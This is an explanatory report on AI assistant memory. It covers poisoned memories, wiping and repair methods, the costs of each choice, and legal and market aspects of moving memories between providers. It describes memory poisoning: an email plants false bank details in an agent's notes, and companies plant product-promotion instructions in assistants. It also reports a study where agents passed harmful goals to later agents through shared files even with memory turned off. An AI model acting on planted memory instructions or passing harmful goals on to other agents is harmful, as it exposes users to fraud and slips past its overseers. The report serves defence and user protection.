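Liu and colleagues assume that only a small share of memories are malicious. DREAM compares each memory with the average, so malicious memories would stand out less if there were many of them. Accuracy also depends on the settings, and on general questions it fell from 61 to 32 percent when the researchers set $k$ too high.

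The rule for restoring weight could also weaken legitimate notes that are rarely used. As the researchers describe it, a memory regains weight only if it is stable and has proved useful often enough. At the settings above, a note that the agent has never needed would lose about a third of its weight in each cycle. This could weaken a note about an allergy, which may go unused for months and then matter a great deal.

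### What a wipe cannot fix

Ameur and colleagues name three things that no method of deleting stored memories can remove: information in the model's weights, the same information in other sources, and copies that left the system before the deletion. If the translator's agency had trained its own model on corrupted translations, for example, wiping the agent's notes would not change that model. The agency would have to return to an earlier version or retrain the model on clean examples.

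A more immediate problem for the translator is that the email with the false bank details is still in her inbox. The agent may read it again the next morning and save the same note, so she should remove the email before she wipes the memory.

Agents can also leave copies of what they remember in plans, working summaries and shared files. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which some agents given harmful goals passed them on to later agents through shared files, even though researchers had turned off their memory feature. In another study they describe, agents learned new procedures from old ones. Removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance, and removing everything derived from them recovered more but not all of it.

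A wipe also can't reverse what the agent has already done. Wang and colleagues limit their rollback to the agent's records and memory for this reason. If the agent has paid a fraudster, the translator needs to call her bank before she works on its notes. She also has to cancel any payment the agent has scheduled elsewhere.

### What a wipe can destroy

The false note is evidence, and its date and source could help the translator find the email, warn the client and show her bank what happened. If she wipes the memory first, she may lose the only record of which payments the note affected. If the product lets her pause memory, she can stop the agent from using the note while she saves a copy and investigates.

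Repair tools for agents can preserve evidence automatically. Wang and colleagues' method quarantines some suspect memories so that a person can inspect them but the agent can't retrieve them. Munirathinam's format offers a soft delete, which hides an entry but keeps it for later review, and a hard delete, which removes the entry and suits privacy requests. Ameur and colleagues' system makes a memory and everything derived from it permanently unreadable, even in backups. That protects secrets well, but it would also prevent an investigator from reading a poisoned memory.

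A wipe can also remove facts that keep people safe. In one of Munirathinam's sample memories, a user called Alice is allergic to peanuts. After a wipe, an assistant planning Alice's meals could recommend a dish containing peanuts, and she might not notice because the assistant had always accounted for her allergy before.

The translator's agent might have a note never to accept new bank details until she has phoned the client. A wipe would remove this rule along with the false account number. If losing the rule raised her chance of a $10,000 loss by 2 percentage points, it would add $200 to the $600 cost of wiping. She should then wipe only if the chance of corruption exceeds 8 percent, rather than 6. She can avoid this extra cost by first checking that the attacker hasn't changed the rule and then copying it into her standing instructions, which usually survive a memory wipe.

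## Does being able to move memories make users freer to leave or start again?

*Portability* is the ability to take personalized state from one product and use it in another. AI companies began advertising it heavily in 2026. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* says that people who have spent months teaching another assistant can import what matters "in under a minute". If that works, the translator would lose much less than 12 hours by leaving. A copy of her notes would also let her wipe a suspect memory and lose less, but only if she can leave out the false note when she restores the rest.

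### A written summary or the full chats

Users can move their memories in two ways. They can paste a prompt from the new provider into the old assistant, then copy the reply into the new one. Or they can download a file of their past chats and upload it to the new service.

The prompt in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* asks the old assistant to list every memory with the date it was saved, in the user's own words where possible. But the old assistant writes the reply, and a user who has only seen an overview of its memory can't easily check the list. The user pastes the list into Claude, which extracts what it considers key information. Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, and Anthropic warns that these imports are experimental and don't always succeed.

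The losses at each step add up. Suppose the translator's old assistant lists notes that hold 90 percent of its memory's value to her, and Claude keeps 80 percent of that. She keeps 72 percent and loses about 3 hours and 20 minutes, worth $168, instead of 12 hours, worth $600. A rival assistant that would save her 8 hours is now worth switching to.

The list also includes the old assistant's interpretations. Gaertner describes a Google demonstration that calls the imported text a "User Onboarding Memory Log", and argues that such a log records a system's interpretation of what the user meant. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026), the study of ChatGPT memories that CJR reported, found that 84 percent of the entries were directly grounded in what users had said. The remaining 16 percent, about 330 entries, could include sensible guesses as well as mistakes.

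Full chats preserve the original wording, including the conversation in which the translator explained why her client wants "impeller". But the new assistant has to find that conversation when it is relevant. Gemini's chat import also includes only text, according to Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini*, so images and project files are not transferred. The table's entries about agents and sources are inferences from how the two methods work.

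| What the translator wants to keep | Written summary | Full chats |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Kept if both assistants include them | Kept only where a chat mentions them |
| Exact wording of old conversations | Mostly lost | Kept |
| Client glossaries in project files | Lost unless she copies them | Lost in Gemini's import unless she copies them |
| The inbox agent's schedule and permissions | Lost | Lost |
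| The source of each note | Mostly lost, though the date may survive | The chat survives, but its link to the note doesn't |

Neither method would help someone who, like Rui's owner, believes a companion can exist only in one model.

### What the companies' tools do

Google launched both methods for Gemini in March 2026 and was still promoting them that November in *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini* (2026). Its launch post said the memory import could transfer personal facts such as a sibling's name, which Claude might drop as unrelated to work.

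According to an April 2026 copy of Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users must be adults with a personal Google account. They can upload up to five chat files a day, each up to 5 gigabytes, and can later delete a single imported chat or everything from one file. At that time, Google did not offer either import method in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

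Anthropic's import tool accepts a written list and is available on every Claude plan. To leave Claude, users can copy their entries from the settings or ask Claude to write out its memories word for word. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta lets people import chat files from other services. According to Meta, people can also export their own information from Meta AI as HTML or JSON files.

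OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* describes a much more limited process. A user can upload exported conversations to a new chat, where ChatGPT can refer to them, but this does not add the old chats to the new account's history or transfer memories, custom instructions or custom GPTs. The translator could ask ChatGPT in her old account to list its memories and paste the reply into the new one, but she would have the same difficulty checking that the list was complete.

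### Choosing what to take

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights nonprofit, has built a tool called Selective Memory for people who don't want to move everything. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, the tool reads a chat file exported from ChatGPT or Claude and flags potentially sensitive conversations, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to black out, then saves a clean file for the new service. The tool runs on the user's device, so people don't have to send their chats to another company for checking.

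It finds sensitive material with simple keyword and pattern rules. A rule matching "diagnosis", for example, would flag the translator's manual on diagnosing pump faults but miss a message about "the lump I found". The rules may also miss local dangers. In a conflict zone, a reference to someone's ethnicity or attendance at a protest could be more dangerous than a medical record, and the exported file could put its owner at risk at a checkpoint.

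The tool also takes time to use. People must install the programming language Python and review their conversations one by one. If the translator had 1,000 chats and spent five seconds on each, the review would take her about 83 minutes. The cleaned file would work with Gemini or Meta, which accept chat files, but not with Claude's import tool. CDT calls the tool "a demonstration to prompt action from prominent AI companies" and has made its code public so that others can adapt it.

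For written lists, Anthropic suggests changing the prompt to exclude sensitive information. This is easier than reviewing chats, but it relies on the old assistant to identify what is sensitive, so the user should still read the list before pasting it.

### Why providers promote imports more than exports

Every provider would like users to switch to it easily but find it hard to leave. In switching-cost theory, an import tool works like an introductory discount because the new provider takes on part of the burden of moving. Google also gains the imported chats, which it uses to improve its services, including by training AI models, according to its help page.

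Smaller providers have more to gain from portability. Suppose one company has 60 of a market's 100 users and another has 20, and easier transfers lead 5 percent of every company's users to leave. The larger company loses three users and can gain at most two, while the smaller one loses one and can gain up to four. This may help explain why Google and Anthropic, which both launched assistants after ChatGPT, advertise their import tools to other companies' users.

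*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) argues that as AI models become more alike, large technology companies are trying to protect their position through the context they hold about users and projects. This is a reason to expect the incentive to keep users to grow. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) makes a similar argument and proposes a portable personal memory that people control. Both are arguments about where the market is heading, and neither measures how many users are trapped.

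The company behind the old assistant can't easily block the written-list method because it uses the ordinary chat window. The company could train its assistant to refuse such requests, but that would also stop users from finding out what it remembers about them. It can more easily obstruct chat exports, through slow downloads or awkward formats.

A shared format would make moving easier. The Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes portability, has published a specification for exported AI conversations that covers their messages, context and metadata (*AI & Data Portability*). *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, July 2026) proposes an open standard for memories. It points out that each company stores memories in its own incompatible form, and that users can't prove a company has deleted them.

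The second problem matters because a transfer only makes a copy. The translator's old provider keeps its notes until she deletes them, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that deletion settings can behave unpredictably. She would be free to use the new assistant, but her private information would be in two places.

### Have these tools led more people to switch?

No published study appears to have measured whether import tools lead more people to switch. Egan and colleagues' card-payment study doesn't report separate results for people who imported memories when they switched and people who started again. Counting imports wouldn't answer the question either, because some people import their memories into a second assistant and keep using the first.

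Researchers might be able to test this using Google's regional limits, by comparing how many people moved to Gemini in the United States and the United Kingdom before and after March 2026. For example, if the monthly share of rivals' users who moved rose from 2 to 3 percent in the United States and from 2 to 2.6 percent in the United Kingdom, the import tool might explain the extra 0.4 percentage points. But Google began giving free users outside Europe personalization from past chats in February 2026, so researchers would have to separate that feature's effect from the import tool's.

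Being able to move memories may not make most people much freer to leave or start again if, as Kirk and colleagues' experiment suggests, they would pay little for personalization. Someone like the translator has more to save, but an import tool would recover only part of it.

### Which memories does the law let users take?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to receive personal data they have given a company, in a format that software can read, and to move it to another company. The right applies when the company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. People can also ask for a direct transfer, but only where this is technically feasible.

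The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains that this right covers data a person has supplied and data a company has observed about them, such as their activity, but not data the company has inferred or generated. This matches guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017. It is unclear whether the right covers an assistant's memories, because they are often the software's rewording of what a person said.

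If the translator says "use British spelling" and the assistant saves "User prefers British spelling", the fact came from her even though the software wrote the note. "User is anxious about losing clients" may be an inference from several conversations. In Zannettou's sample, users could claim only 4 percent of the notes if every note the system created on its own were excluded. Up to 84 percent might qualify if a note only had to be grounded in what the user had said. About half of the notes contained psychological insights, so the notes people find most revealing may be the hardest to claim.

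The Data Transfer Initiative's *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) also favored excluding inferred data from portability. Excluding it has practical advantages, since it is hard to say which inferences belong to the user, but it also suits companies that want to keep their profiles of users. Google and Meta were among the organization's founding partners.

Europeans can also use the GDPR's separate right of access, which includes personal data that a company has inferred. The company normally has a month to respond, which is much slower than pasting a prompt, but the company has a legal duty to give a complete answer, whereas an assistant may leave something out. The translator could request a copy and paste the useful parts into her new assistant.

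Two newer EU laws go further for some services. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to offer free, continuous portability for the services the European Commission designates. The Commission can designate virtual assistants, but none was among the 22 services it chose in September 2023. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 12, 2027. These rules may help the translator's agency, which buys software for its business, more than the translator herself.

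In the United States, people's rights to their data depend largely on which state they live in. New America's *The Data Portability Act* notes that California, like the EU, requires companies to provide data in a usable format that people can pass on "without hindrance". California may give users more of what an assistant has inferred about them, because its attorney general concluded in 2022 that companies must disclose, on request, their internal inferences about consumers. Utah's Digital Choice Act was due to take effect in July 2026, but as passed in 2025 it gave portability rights to users of social media, not AI assistants.

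A right to a file doesn't guarantee that another product can use it. *Data Portability Revisited* argues that current legal ideas of portability serve companies more than individuals. USENIX's *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*, a June 2026 talk, identifies usability, incompatible systems and a lack of trust as remaining obstacles. The law obliges the old provider to release data but doesn't force a new one to build a tool that accepts it, so Google was able to withhold its import tools from Europe.

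### When the provider sells the memories

The failure of Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters and companions, put users' saved state up for sale. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026) that the company announced its bankruptcy on October 12. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

Forty-two state attorneys general objected to Character.AI's sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In early December a buyer won Character.AI's platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but the sale still needed court approval. Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026) that the service would keep running and that user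 data would move with it, except for accounts and data belonging to people under 18.

For adults, the transfer is almost the reverse of portability. Their characters and conversations can stay in place, so they don't have to rebuild anything, but the company that holds them changes. Someone who disclosed private matters to Character.AI may trust the buyer less. Exporting the chats doesn't delete the company's copy, so anyone who doesn't want the buyer to have them also has to delete them before the transfer.

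The terms for minors protect their data from a new owner but also cut them off from the service. A teenager who had built a character over many months would need a copy of that data to recreate it elsewhere. The sale price doesn't show how much the memories were worth, because the buyer was bidding for the whole platform.

US bankruptcy law gives users some protection if a company's privacy policy prohibits the sale of personal data. The company can then sell the data only with a court's approval, after an independent privacy ombudsman is appointed. But users have no general right to veto the sale, and they have much less protection if the policy already allows data to be transferred in a sale.

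### When a fresh start brings back the old problem

Someone may leave an assistant or wipe its memory because it has stored something false. If they then import everything, the error moves to the new assistant. Anthropic's prompt could copy a planted instruction intact, because it calls for every "always do X" rule in the original words. Columbia Journalism Review notes that some of the companies Microsoft caught planting memories had told assistants to recommend their products first. The next assistant could receive such an instruction as if it were the user's own preference.

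Importing memories can also make an error harder to trace. The old product may have recorded that a false account number came from a suspicious email, but in the new one, the number is part of a list the user pasted. Repair methods that trace a note to its source could not link the number to the email.

Suppose again that there is a 10 percent chance the translator's AI system has a false note in its memory, which would cost her $10,000. She exports the notes, resets the memory and considers importing them again. Each note, true or false, has a 90 percent chance of surviving the import. Reading 40 notes would take her 20 minutes, or $17 of her time, and she would have an 80 percent chance of recognizing a false one.

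| What she does | Lost notes and reading time | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the memory | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Wipes it and imports nothing | $600 | $0 | $600 |
| Wipes it and imports everything | $60 | $900 | $960 |
| Wipes it, reads the list and imports what looks right | $77 | $180 | $257 |

Importing everything is barely better than leaving the memory alone. Reading the list first is the best option here, but that depends on how well she can spot the error. If she would catch a false note only one time in five, the total cost would rise to $797 and she should import nothing. She could do better by leaving out all payment details and copying them again from signed contracts, since errors in those notes could cost her the most.

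Full chat imports are harder to review because a false statement may appear in many conversations. They can also contain other people's information. Before uploading a year of chats to Gemini, the translator would need to check whether her contracts allow her to share clients' confidential texts with another company, particularly one that may train its models on them.

Some people would be safer with no imported memory. Tech and Social Cohesion gives the example of an assistant for young peacebuilders that keeps nothing after a session ends. Its users have to explain themselves each time, but they can leave without moving anything, and someone who seizes a phone won't find months of conversations stored in the assistant.
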